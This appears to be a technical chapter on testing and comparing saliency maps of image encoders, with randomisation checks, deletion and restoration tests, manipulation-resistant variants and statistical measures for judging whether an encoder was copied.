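The two encoders share the same coordinates only at the pixels. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its change and summing the products within 32-pixel blocks gives a 7 by 7 map for any architecture. The approximation is weakest at the pixels because every nonlinear layer lies between them and the embedding, but the sum should still be compared with 2D for each encoder. Masking the same blocks in the input to both encoders gives a second check that doesn't use gradients.

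Several differences between two maps can come from the method alone:

| What differs | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One map is smoother | Larger cells and interpolation | Average both maps over the same blocks |
| One map covers more of the image | Averaging gradients over positions | Use the cell-by-cell product |
| One map has isolated spots in the background | High-norm tokens | Inspect the norms and attention weights, or add a register |
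| One map is blank | Unused final tokens, or the ReLU | Move to the last attention layer and show negative values |
| One map has a regular pattern | Convolutions that skip cells | Repeat the map at another layer |

Drawing each encoder's map at two reasonable layers shows whether the choice of layer affects the map as much as the choice of encoder does, a check similar to changing the hidden message. In a dispute over copying, it also helps to include an independent encoder with the same architecture as the original, because the two then have identical layers and grids and differ only in training. Ren and colleagues trained encoders like this, but they don't say whether the four independent encoders in their figure are among them.

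## Testing whether a map reflects the encoder

Before comparing the maps of two encoders, a researcher needs to know that each map depends on its own encoder. Otherwise, the maps may agree only because both follow the outlines in the photograph. If the maps are noisy, they may also disagree even when one encoder is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the other.

### Randomising the weights

The simplest check is to replace the encoder's trained weights with random ones and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing anything the encoder learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the layers cumulatively from the output to the input, and also one at a time while leaving the rest intact.

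| Method | Effect of random weights on the map | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Clear change | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Clear change | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost none | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost none | Fail |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Outlines remain, but the signs change | Unclear |

Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM map. Both produced maps much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, still showed the shape of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of an Inception-v3. The correlation between the original map and the map after randomisation fell to zero almost immediately if they kept the signs of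 the values, but stayed high if they took absolute values.

Grad-CAM did not pass on every measure. The researchers used several, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. On SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained new networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Grad-CAM's maps of handwritten digits became more fragmented. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and someone who saw only that map could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

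Later work weakened the case against the failing methods. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, report that the original code for both guided methods had a flaw that made them insensitive. They repeated the layer-by-layer test on five networks and 900 ImageNet photographs, and every method passed, including both guided ones. But their criterion was lenient, because a method passed if the SSIM between its new maps and the originals, averaged over all layers and images, was 0.99 or lower. A strong reaction to a few layers could therefore hide a lack of reaction to the others. They did not test Grad-CAM on its own.

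A more basic objection comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. One of the factors in the SSIM of two maps A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the SSIM. A method that outputs random noise therefore gets a nearly perfect score. Noisy gradient methods benefit from this too. In a separate test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues blurred the highlighted regions and measured the fall in the class score. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients there, the reverse of its ranking in the randomisation test.

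They also show that a faithful map should sometimes change little when weights are randomised. When they randomised one late convolutional layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, because a shortcut carried most of the signal around that layer. The network had hardly changed, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented it. Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose two equally large groups of activations, one ten times as strong as the other, are given random weights. If the strong group's total is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it only about 3% of the time. This matters for Grad-CAM because its regions come directly from the activations.

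Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be used only to detect whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a plant disease classifier, gives an example of a clear pass. Randomising the last stage and the classifier head made the Grad-CAM maps nearly uniform, and they no longer followed the leaf.

### Randomisation without classes

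The weight test carries over to distance maps with few changes:

1. Choose a set of clean and modified images and draw the trained encoder's distance maps.
2. Randomise the encoder's last block. Run both images of each pair through it again, and recompute D and the map.
3. Continue one block at a time towards the input.
4. Correlate each new map with the original, keeping the negative cells, and repeat everything with several random seeds.

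If the embedding is the pooled activations, there are no weights above the last activation maps, so even step 2 changes the activations. If the encoder ends in a linear layer, randomising that layer alone changes only the channel weights, and much of the original pattern may remain. Some normalisation layers store averages from training that no longer fit the random weights, so it is sensible to recompute them on ordinary photographs. Otherwise the activations may explode or vanish. A map that is blank because D is almost zero shouldn't count as a pass.

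SimCLR and MAE train without labels, so there are no labels to shuffle. For SimCLR, one could instead pair each image with an altered version of a different image and train a new encoder, but this takes a lot of compute, and it wouldn't work for MAE, which doesn't train on pairs. With less compute, one can test whether the map depends on its target by keeping the encoder and replacing the difference between the embeddings, f(x') − f(x), with a random vector of the same length.

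In the whisker example, the difference is (0.5, 0) and the distance map is 1 at the top left and 0.5 at the bottom right. If we replace the difference with (0.3, 0.4), the map becomes 0.6 at the top left, 0.8 at the top right and 0.3 at the bottom right. The hooves now have the highest value, so the map does depend on the target. But the top left still has twice the value of the bottom right, because the whisker channel's activations set that ratio whatever the target.

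A method can pass the weight test and still highlight the wrong regions, as Grad-CAM did for the VGG-16 that could not use the bottom of its images.

### Removing the highlighted regions

Deletion and insertion tests check whether the highlighted regions matter to the encoder. In the deletion test for a map of an image's own embedding, we remove regions from most to least salient and record how far the embedding moves from f(x). The map passes if the embedding moves further than when we remove regions in random order. Crabbé and van der Schaar ran this check on their label-free maps and found that hiding the top-ranked pixels shifted the embedding more than hiding random ones.

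The comparison with random order is essential because a map's margin over it depends heavily on the photographs. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.081, against 0.211 for random order (lower is better), and its insertion score was 0.888, against 0.605 (higher is better). In *AgroVisNet*, where leaves fill most of the picture, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had insertion scores of 0.932 and 0.925, but random order scored 0.902, so even an insertion score above 0.9 is hard to interpret without that comparison.

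Removing part of an image also creates an image unlike those the network saw in training. Wang and colleagues point out that a drop in the output may come from the loss of an important feature or from the disturbance itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by defining faithfulness with two conditions. The map must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, and training must have prepared the network for inputs changed in that way. The paper argues that gradient methods fail the first condition, because local slopes don't predict the effect of large changes, while methods that hide parts of the input fail the second.

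The choice of filler can decide the result. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested maps for a breast MRI classifier built on DINOv3. They removed patches by painting them black or white, filling them with the darkest value in the scan, or blocking the transformer's attention to them. The table gives the deletion scores.

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Blocked attention |
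|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every method is close to random, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. With blocked attention, all three are clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor separation with black patches to unnatural pixel values, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their white patches were just as far outside the normal range and separated the methods better. They prefer blocking attention, which removes a patch from the computation without changing its pixels. A ResNet has no attention to block, so comparing one with a transformer requires another way to remove regions.

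Their study also suggests that good results for Grad-CAM with class scores may not carry over to encoder maps made without them. When they removed the dependence on a class by averaging each method's maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, and its confidence interval then overlapped with that of random order. HiResCAM's score hardly changed, at 0.421. This evidence is limited because an average over classes is not the same as an embedding distance, and the classifier was right only 57% of the time.

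When the target is a similarity score, the result also depends on whether pixels are deleted from one image of the pair or from both. Sammani and colleagues tried both versions on a SimCLRv2 encoder, with lower scores being better. When they altered one image, multiplying pixel gradients by the pixels scored 0.102, much better than 0.236 for their basic Grad-CAM variant. When they altered both, the order reversed, with 0.895 against 0.764. Another reason to keep one image fixed is that the second version is hard to interpret, because two fully blanked images are identical and so their similarity ends at its maximum.

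Sammani and colleagues also report average drop, which measures how far the score falls when only the highlighted regions remain. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) uses deletion and insertion instead because a 2024 critique identified a flaw in average drop.

### Restoring the clean image

For a distance map, the clean image is a natural filler because it shows what each region looked like before the modification. Starting from the modified image, we can restore the clean pixels region by region, from hottest to coldest, and recompute D each time. The map passes if D falls faster than it does when the regions are restored in random order. For insertion, we start from the clean image and copy the modified regions into it. When the modification is a faint hidden message, the mixed images look almost the same as the two originals, so the encoder never has to process a black square.

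This check gives different results for the two maps in the whisker example. Suppose each region of the image affects only its own cell. Restoring the bottom right removes the new whiskers and lowers D from 0.25 to 0. Restoring the top left changes nothing, because that region is the same in both images. The distance map ranks the top left first, so it fails at the first step, while the change-weighted map ranks the bottom right first and passes.

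The check has limitations. If a hidden message works only as a whole, D barely falls until most of the image is clean, whatever the order. If two regions carry the same information, restoring either one alone has little effect. Restoring single regions as well as growing sets of them is therefore useful.

Huber and colleagues applied the same idea to face recognition by pasting patches into photographs. They built their test set, Patch-LFW, from pairs of faces that current systems match almost perfectly, which leaves few other causes of error. To make two photographs of one person look different, they pasted 27 small squares from a photograph of someone else into one of them. To make two people look alike, they pasted squares from one person's photograph into the other's. The ArcFace network's false match rate rose from 0.5% to 66%, and its false non-match rate rose from 0.5% to 61%.

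A good map should locate the squares that caused the mistakes. Huber and colleagues restored the original pixels 5% at a time, in the order given by each map, and measured the area under the error curve, where lower is better. For false matches with ArcFace, random order scored 12.96, their gradient method, xSSAB, scored 8.34, and the three versions of the occlusion method xFace scored between 4.58 and 6.86. The gradient map was therefore less accurate than xFace's but still contained information about the cause.

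Measuring the errors is better than counting how much heat falls on the squares, because a square on the cheek may have had no effect, and a faithful map should then show little heat there. Still, pasted squares have sharp edges and replace whole facial features, so a method that finds them may not find a faint pattern spread over the image, such as StegGuard's messages.

### Two networks with known differences

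All of these checks apply to one network at a time. Comparing encoders requires a method that detects when one network relies on something more than another does. The BAM benchmark, from *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), comes closest to testing this.

They cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. This gave 1,000 images for each combination of object and scene, or 100,000 in total. On these images, they trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. The object network was right 91.1% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance, on images without the pasted objects. The scene network's accuracy rose slightly without them, from 94.0% to 95.5%. The object network therefore depends heavily on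 the pasted object, while the scene network hardly depends on it at all.

For each network, the researchers scaled every map to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the heat on the object over the images that the network classified correctly. The model contrast score is the difference between these averages:

contrast = heat on the object in the object network − heat on the object in the scene network

A method that mostly traces outlines scores near zero because the dog's outline is the same for both networks. BAM also has two tests that use a single network.

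| Test | What changes | Best methods | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model contrast | The network | TCAV, then Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad third, plain gradient low |
| Input dependence | Whether an unimportant object is present | Grad-CAM and plain gradient | Random regions score about 50% |
| Input independence | A dog that barely affects the output appears | Grad-CAM and plain gradient | Most others wrongly highlight the dog in over 80% of images |

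Grad-CAM was the best of the saliency maps. TCAV is not one of them, because it measures how sensitive a network is to a concept such as "dog" and does not draw a map. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image. The plain gradient did well on both single-network tests but had low contrast between networks, so good results for one network don't guarantee that a method can compare two.

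For a finer comparison, Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks, pasting dogs into one scene class for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. A dog reveals more about the scene when fewer classes contain dogs. The saliency Grad-CAM assigned to the dog closely tracked how much accuracy each network lost when the researchers removed the dog, while guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed from one network to the next.

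For bamboo forests, removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points in the networks with dogs in one to six scene classes, and by at most 2 points in the rest. The networks in effect formed two groups, and a method could follow the trend closely just by distinguishing between them. BAM therefore doesn't show that Grad-CAM can detect a small difference, such as a copied encoder relying slightly less on the background than the original.

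The two main networks also had different targets, an object score and a scene score, which may explain some of the contrast. To adapt the test to encoders, one could remove the final layers and draw distance maps for images with and without the object, so that both networks have the same kind of target. But the scene network's embedding may still represent dogs even if its classifier ignores them, especially since both networks started from one trained on ImageNet. So the correct answer for each encoder would have to come from measuring how far its embedding moves when the object is removed, relative to its typical distance between images. Grad-CAM's results on BAM are encouraging for such maps, but they don't replace this test.

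### Changing the map but not the output

A developer can also train a network to produce misleading maps by adding a penalty to the usual loss. The penalty pushes the saliency map towards a chosen pattern, such as the border of the image. The network can keep most of its accuracy while its maps highlight regions other than the ones it uses.

In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) tested this on networks that tell real irises from fakes such as printouts and contact lenses. Networks trained towards a border pattern scored 0.977, and those trained towards regions people marked as useful scored 0.972. Grad-CAM's maps for the first group followed the border.

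DiffGradCAM defends against this kind of manipulation by taking the gradient of one class score minus the average of the others, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose a manipulated network adds the same amount h(x), which depends on the image border, to every class score. The probabilities stay the same, but Grad-CAM includes the gradient of h(x) and highlights the border. In DiffGradCAM, h(x) cancels when the average is subtracted.

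The researchers fine-tuned four ImageNet networks towards the border pattern and measured the mean squared difference between the maps before and after fine-tuning. Lower numbers mean the maps changed less.

| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| HiResCAM | 0.134 | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.083 |
| DiffGradCAM | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
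| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++ | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

DiffGradCAM reduced the maps' movement under manipulation by more than half on three networks but had no effect on ConvNeXt. Grad-CAM++ achieved a similar reduction on those three without the new target. On unmanipulated networks, DiffGradCAM's maps were almost identical to Grad-CAM's, so the protection has little downside. But Piland and colleagues do not report an attack designed against DiffGradCAM. A method that always produced the same map would get a perfect score on this measure, so resistance to manipulation is only useful in a method that also passes the randomisation test.

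DiffGradCAM can't be applied directly to an encoder because it needs class scores, but the same reasoning suggests a choice of target. If users compare embeddings only by cosine similarity, a manipulated encoder can multiply each embedding by a positive factor that depends on the image's border. This changes a map based on Euclidean distance without changing any cosine similarity. A map based on cosine distance is unaffected, which is another reason to match the target to how people use the embedding.

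The comparison can still be fooled by someone who copies an encoder and alters the copy so that its maps look unlike the original's. This is possible because gradients describe how an encoder's output would change if the image changed slightly, and two encoders can give nearly the same embeddings for all ordinary photographs while their gradients differ.

Piland and colleagues consider deletion and insertion tests unsuitable for their experiments because they wanted to measure how far the maps moved. The tests are still useful for judging a suspicious map. If the map highlights the border, but removing or restoring the border barely changes the embedding, the map is wrong, whatever the reason.

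### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers in language processing had a similar argument about attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. For each text, they also searched for very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. They argued that if different weights lead to the same prediction, the original weights can't be the reason for it.

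In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that the alternative weights did not come from any trained network, since Jain and Wallace had changed them separately for each text and left everything else fixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete networks to produce different attention. They also showed that uniform weights worked about as well as learned ones on some of the datasets, so those datasets were of little use for studying attention. A simpler network did better with the learned weights than with the alternative ones, which suggests that the learned weights contained information about the task. The paper also argues that even where an alternative exists, the original may still be one valid explanation among several.

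Jain and Wallace's argument from weak correlation does not apply to gradient maps, because gradients were one of the standards they compared attention weights against. Their argument from alternative weights applies only in a changed form. Attention weights are part of the computation, so a researcher can replace them and run the network again. A gradient map is calculated afterwards, so replacing it does not affect the output. Producing a different map with the same output requires changing the network, as in the border experiments.

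Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply then also applies. A retrained network's map may correctly describe a different way of reaching the same answer, so it doesn't prove that the original network's map was wrong. In the h(x) example, though, the map highlights something that cancels out of the probabilities, so it is misleading as an explanation of the prediction. Deletion can help distinguish these two cases.

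*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes attention from text to image regions as often unfaithful, but still uses it as the input to a linear formula that estimates each region's influence. Attention can help estimate influence even when it is a poor explanation by itself.

### Impossibility results

Passing tests on some images doesn't guarantee that a map is reliable on others, and for one broad family of methods no such guarantee can exist. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who sees only a map and wants to infer how the network would behave if a feature changed, for example whether brightening a region would raise the output. Any rule for reading the map has two success rates, one for cases where the answer is yes and one for cases where it is no. The researchers prove that in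 the worst case these rates add up to no more than 1, the same total as for a coin toss.

The proof assumes that the method is complete, meaning that the map's values add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output, and linear, meaning that the map of a sum of two networks is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on game theory, have both properties. The proof also assumes that the family of possible networks is rich enough, a condition that neural networks easily meet. In such a family, one can change how a network behaves near an image and compensate elsewhere so that the map stays the same. The result concerns what a map can guarantee for every network in the family. It doesn't show that maps are usually no better than chance for networks trained on real data.

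Standard Grad-CAM falls outside the theorem because the ReLU makes it nonlinear and its values don't generally add up to the output. This doesn't guarantee that its maps reflect the encoder. The theorem would cover integrated gradients with the embedding distance as the target and the clean image as the baseline.

The change-weighted map at the last layer of a pooled encoder is a special case because D depends on that layer's activations through a known formula. The family of possible functions is therefore not rich, and the map divides 2D exactly among the cells. The remaining uncertainty is about the layers between the pixels and those cells, which the map does not describe.

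Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than a complicated map. For a clean image and an altered copy, the question might be how much of the distance between their embeddings depends on the upper right corner. To answer it, one can restore that corner from the clean image and run the encoder once more. Testing every cell of a 7 by 7 grid separately takes 49 extra runs.

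## Measuring how alike two encoders' maps are

Ren and colleagues compared their maps by eye, which is unreliable. Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built *VAC-CNN*, a tool for comparing the heatmaps of many image classifiers at once. They note that differences between networks are hard to pick out from heatmaps alone, and that a numerical measure should go with them. Choosing a measure that fits the question, and knowing what score two unrelated encoders would get, is harder than calculating the number.

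### Putting both maps on one scale

The two maps need the same number of cells. Software usually enlarges both to the size of the image, which is fine for display. But enlarging a 7 by 7 map to 224 by 224 produces 50,176 pixels from only 49 separate values, so a p-value that treats the pixels as independent will be far too small. Averaging the finer map down to the coarser grid is safer.

The raw values also need rescaling, because one encoder's embedding distances may be many times larger than another's. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compare the maps of three kinds of network with records of where people looked. They prepare every map in four steps:

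1. Enlarge the map to the size of the image by interpolation.
2. Set negative values to zero.
3. Subtract the smallest value and divide by the range, so that the map runs from 0 to 1.
4. Divide by the total, so that the map adds up to 1.

The result has the form of a probability distribution over the image. Step 2 discards the negative cells, which are informative in a change-weighted map. Step 3 discards any heat that is the same everywhere, and step 4 discards the overall strength of the response.

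A blank map, one with no positive cells, has a total of zero, so step 4 fails. Distance maps can easily be blank after the ReLU. A study should report how many blank maps each encoder produced, because excluding them limits the comparison to images for which neither encoder's map is blank.

### Choosing a measure

Suppose two encoders produce the 2 by 2 maps A = [3, 1, 1, 1] and B = [1, 1, 1, 3], written row by row. A peaks at the top left and B at the bottom right. Cosine similarity multiplies the maps cell by cell, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the maps' Euclidean lengths. Here the sum is 8 and each map has length √12, so the cosine is 8/12, or 0.67. Pearson correlation does the same after subtracting each map's mean. The maps become [1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5] and [−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5], and the result is −1/3, or −0.33.

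The cosine is high because every cell contains at least 1, and this shared background counts as agreement. Pearson correlation depends only on where each map is above or below its own average.

Other measures start from the maps P and Q, scaled to add up to 1. Jensen-Shannon similarity compares both with their average, M:

JSS = 1 − ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) − ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

Chi-square similarity (CSS) is 1 − Σ (P − Q)² / (P + Q). Shared heat, which eye-tracking researchers call SIM, is the sum over all cells of the smaller of the two maps' values. The table gives the scores for the example, with and without first subtracting each map's smallest value.

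| Measure | Original maps | Minimum subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.67 | 0 |
| Pearson | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Spearman | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Jensen-Shannon similarity | 0.87 | 0 |
| Chi-square similarity | 0.67 | −1 |
| Shared heat | 0.67 | 0 |
| Same hottest cell | No | No |

A single subtraction changes the Jensen-Shannon score from 0.87 to 0, so a published score means little unless the paper also reports how the maps were prepared. Only the two correlations and which cell is hottest stay the same.

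If two maps each have a single hot cell, in different places, their Pearson correlation is −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of cells. On a 7 by 7 grid that is −0.02, so two concentrated maps that disagree completely score about the same as two unrelated maps. A single extreme value can also dominate the result. The maps [100, 1, 2, 3] and [100, 3, 2, 1] have a Pearson correlation above 0.99, although their last three cells are in opposite order. This is a risk with vision transformers, whose high-norm tokens can create such peaks.

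Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank and gives 0.2 for the same two maps. Its disadvantage is that the order of nearly blank cells counts as much as the order of hot ones. After a ReLU, many cells tie at zero, so the score depends heavily on which cells are blank.

SSIM compares two maps patch by patch and averages the results, so two maps with small hot spots in different corners can score high because most of both maps is blank. Where both maps are flat, their variances and covariance are zero, and the factor given earlier equals 1. On enlarged maps, SSIM also compares the smooth transitions created by interpolation.

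Overlap of the hottest cells is the easiest measure to explain to a non-specialist. It takes the five hottest cells of each 7 by 7 map and divides the number of cells in both sets by the number in either. Two random choices of five cells score about 0.06 on average. The measure ignores everything outside the top five, and cells with almost equal heat can fall on either side of the cutoff.

Eye-tracking research offers more measures. Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, adapted ten of them to compare saliency maps with the built-in heatmaps of a more transparent network. Many such measures treat one map as correct, which suits a comparison with human gaze better than one between two encoders. Kullback-Leibler divergence, for example, depends on the order of the two maps and becomes infinite if the reference map is zero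 in a cell where the other is not.

The measures can also disagree about which of two networks is closer to a reference. Stefani and colleagues fine-tuned all of a vision transformer on chest X-rays, trained only the classification layer and class token in a second version, and compared both with a radiologist's gaze. The mostly frozen version was much closer to the gaze by chi-square similarity (0.56 against 0.08) but further from it by Pearson correlation (−0.04 against 0.16). A researcher could have supported either conclusion by reporting only the measure that favoured it.

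For two encoders, Pearson correlation on the coarser grid is a reasonable default because it handles negative values and ignores differences in scale. Also reporting the overlap of the highest-valued cells guards against a result that depends on one extreme value. Researchers should choose the measures before seeing the scores.

### Why unrelated encoders can score high

Photographers usually put their subject near the middle, so two encoders that both respond to the main object will have similar maps for most photographs. Eye-tracking researchers have the same problem, because people tend to look at the centre of a screen. The shuffled AUC, one of the measures Amorim and colleagues list, corrects for this by using points people looked at in other images as the comparison.

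A similar correction works for encoders. It compares encoder A's map of one photograph with encoder B's map of a different photograph, over many such mismatched pairs. If maps of the same photograph correlate at 0.60 and mismatched maps at 0.45, only the remaining 0.15 depends on the particular photograph. Another option is to subtract each encoder's average map over all images before calculating the correlation.

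A coarse grid can hide disagreement between two maps. Suppose two encoders respond to neighbouring details, and a fine grid gives [4, 0, 0, 0] for one and [0, 4, 0, 0] for the other, a correlation of −0.33. Averaging each pair of cells turns both maps into [2, 0], which raises the correlation to 1.

Having few cells also makes chance agreement more common. If the cells of two unrelated maps were independent, the correlation between the maps would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 1), where N is the number of cells. That is 0.14 for a 7 by 7 grid and 0.35 for a 3 by 3 grid, the size a standard ResNet gives for StegGuard's 96-pixel photographs. On the smaller grid, about one unrelated pair in twelve would correlate above 0.5, and one in nine would have the same hottest cell. Neighbouring cells in real maps tend to have similar values, which makes chance agreement even more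 common, so a few example images are weak evidence that two encoders' maps are alike.

The modification to the image can also make the two maps agree. If a black square covers the lower left of an image, any encoder that responds to the square may have a hot region there. Faint changes can have a similar effect. Lorenz and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial changes shifted the highlighted region consistently across all the models tested.

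To allow for this, a researcher can make a third map, d, from the average pixel change in each cell, and calculate how strongly the encoders' maps correlate beyond what both share with d. The standard formula for this partial correlation is

r_AB·d = (r_AB − r_Ad r_Bd) / √[(1 − r_Ad²)(1 − r_Bd²)]

where r_AB is the correlation between the two encoders' maps, and r_Ad and r_Bd are their correlations with the pixel change. If the encoders' maps correlate at 0.6 and each correlates at 0.7 with the pixel change, the partial correlation is only 0.22. The formula removes only linear effects. Two encoders might both respond to the edges of a changed region, for example, and the average pixel change would not fully account for that.

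### Four groups for comparison

Because of these effects, a correlation of 0.6 between the maps of an original encoder and a suspected copy has no fixed meaning. Interpreting it requires comparing it with the correlations for pairs of encoders whose relationship is known.

| Comparison | What the two maps have in common | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same encoder, other images | The encoder and its grid | The map hardly depends on the image |
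| Independent encoder, same architecture and data | Image, modification, grid, training data | Separate training leads to similar regions |
| Independent encoder, other architecture | Image and modification | Most trained encoders respond there |
| Randomised encoder | Image, modification, architecture | Agreement does not require training |

Comparing an encoder's maps of different images shows how much of the agreement between two encoders comes from a fixed pattern, such as a preference for the centre. A randomised encoder has the same architecture as the original but random weights. Its maps may still resemble the original's, because edges and strong contrasts produce large activations in untrained networks too.

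Independent encoders with the same architecture and training data are the most important group because they differ from a copy only in not being derived from the original. They are also the most expensive to obtain, since someone usually has to train them. Suppose a suspected copy scores 0.80, independent encoders with other architectures score 0.40, and those with the same architecture score 0.72. The suspect then scores 0.40 higher than the encoders with other architectures, but only 0.08 higher than those with the same architecture.

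Some evidence from a different measure suggests that architecture has this much influence. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compares 69 networks by how often an adversarial image made for one also fools another. Changing the architecture altered this similarity more than changing the initial weights or the training settings. The two independent groups should therefore stay separate in the analysis.

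### A test over many images

The test asks whether related encoders agree with the original more than independent ones do.

1. Fix the images, modification, target, layer, grid and measure in advance.
2. Draw the original's map and every other encoder's map for each image.
3. Calculate each encoder's agreement with the original on every image, and average over the images.
4. Subtract the average for the independent encoders from the average for the related ones.
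5. Shuffle the labels "related" and "independent" among the encoders, recalculate the difference, and repeat for every possible arrangement of the labels.

The p-value is the share of arrangements in which the difference is at least as large as the observed one. With four related and four independent encoders there are 70 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. With one suspect and 19 independent encoders, the minimum is 1/20, or 0.05. With one suspect and four independent encoders, as in Ren and colleagues' figure, the p-value can't fall below 0.2, however large the difference.

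Adding images does not solve this problem. Suppose the difference between a suspect and one independent encoder varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over 1,000 images, the standard error of the average is about 0.01, so a gap of 0.03 is statistically clear. But this only shows that these two encoders differ. A second independent encoder might agree with the original more than the suspect does because of its random starting weights.

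When a study compares every encoder with every other, the pairs are not independent observations. Ten encoders give 45 pairs, but each encoder appears in nine of them. Permutation tests can account for this dependence by shuffling the encoders' labels instead of the pairs.

Shuffling the labels also assumes that they would be interchangeable if copying had no effect. This assumption fails if the related encoders all share the original's architecture and the independent ones do not. Another problem is that StegGuard tunes its hidden messages to the original encoder, so related encoders may agree more on those messages but no more on ordinary changes. Repeating the test with random noise or occlusion would show whether the agreement is specific to the messages.

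### Levels found for separately trained networks

Stefani and colleagues' study of human gaze is among the most recent to measure agreement between architectures. They compared a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT) and Vision Mamba, which processes image patches as a sequence and carries a running summary from one patch to the next. They started with ImageNet-trained weights for all three and adapted the models to recognise 200 bird species, three diagnoses on chest X-rays, and seven facial expressions. The table gives the average Pearson correlations between the models' maps on the test images, with Grad-CAM used for the ResNet.

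| Maps compared | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ViT | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50 and Mamba | 0.16 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| ViT and Mamba | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| ResNet-50 and human gaze | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| ViT and human gaze | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Mamba and human gaze | 0.13 | −0.01 | −0.11 |

For birds and faces, the ResNet's maps matched human gaze about as well as they matched the transformer's maps. A person and a ResNet share no weights or architecture, so a correlation of 0.74 can arise just because the bird is the obvious thing to look at. On such photographs, a suspected copy would have to score well above this level for the agreement to be meaningful evidence of copying. The ResNet and the transformer agreed much less on chest X-rays, which have no single obvious object.

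The low scores for Mamba are harder to interpret. Each architecture had its own mapping method. The ResNet's maps came from Grad-CAM, and those for the transformer and Mamba came from two versions of relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the layers. The method alone can make a large difference. On chest X-rays, three methods applied to the same ResNet gave correlations with human gaze of 0.15, 0.21 and 0.35. Each map was also computed for whichever class its network predicted. The networks were right on 79%, 81% and 64% of the X-rays, so some comparisons must have been between maps for different diagnoses.

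For Mamba on chest X-rays, the Jensen-Shannon similarity with human gaze was 0.82 and the chi-square similarity 0.87, the highest in the study, but the Pearson correlation was −0.01. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the map correctly shows where the network looks but gives no information about how strongly. The high similarities could also arise if the map was spread thinly over the whole chest and the radiologist's gaze also covered most of it. For example, the maps [11, 9, 11, 9] and [11, 11, 9, 9] have a correlation of zero, but their Jensen-Shannon and chi-square similarities are both at least 0.99 because both maps are nearly even. Scoring a completely uniform map against the gaze would help distinguish these explanations.

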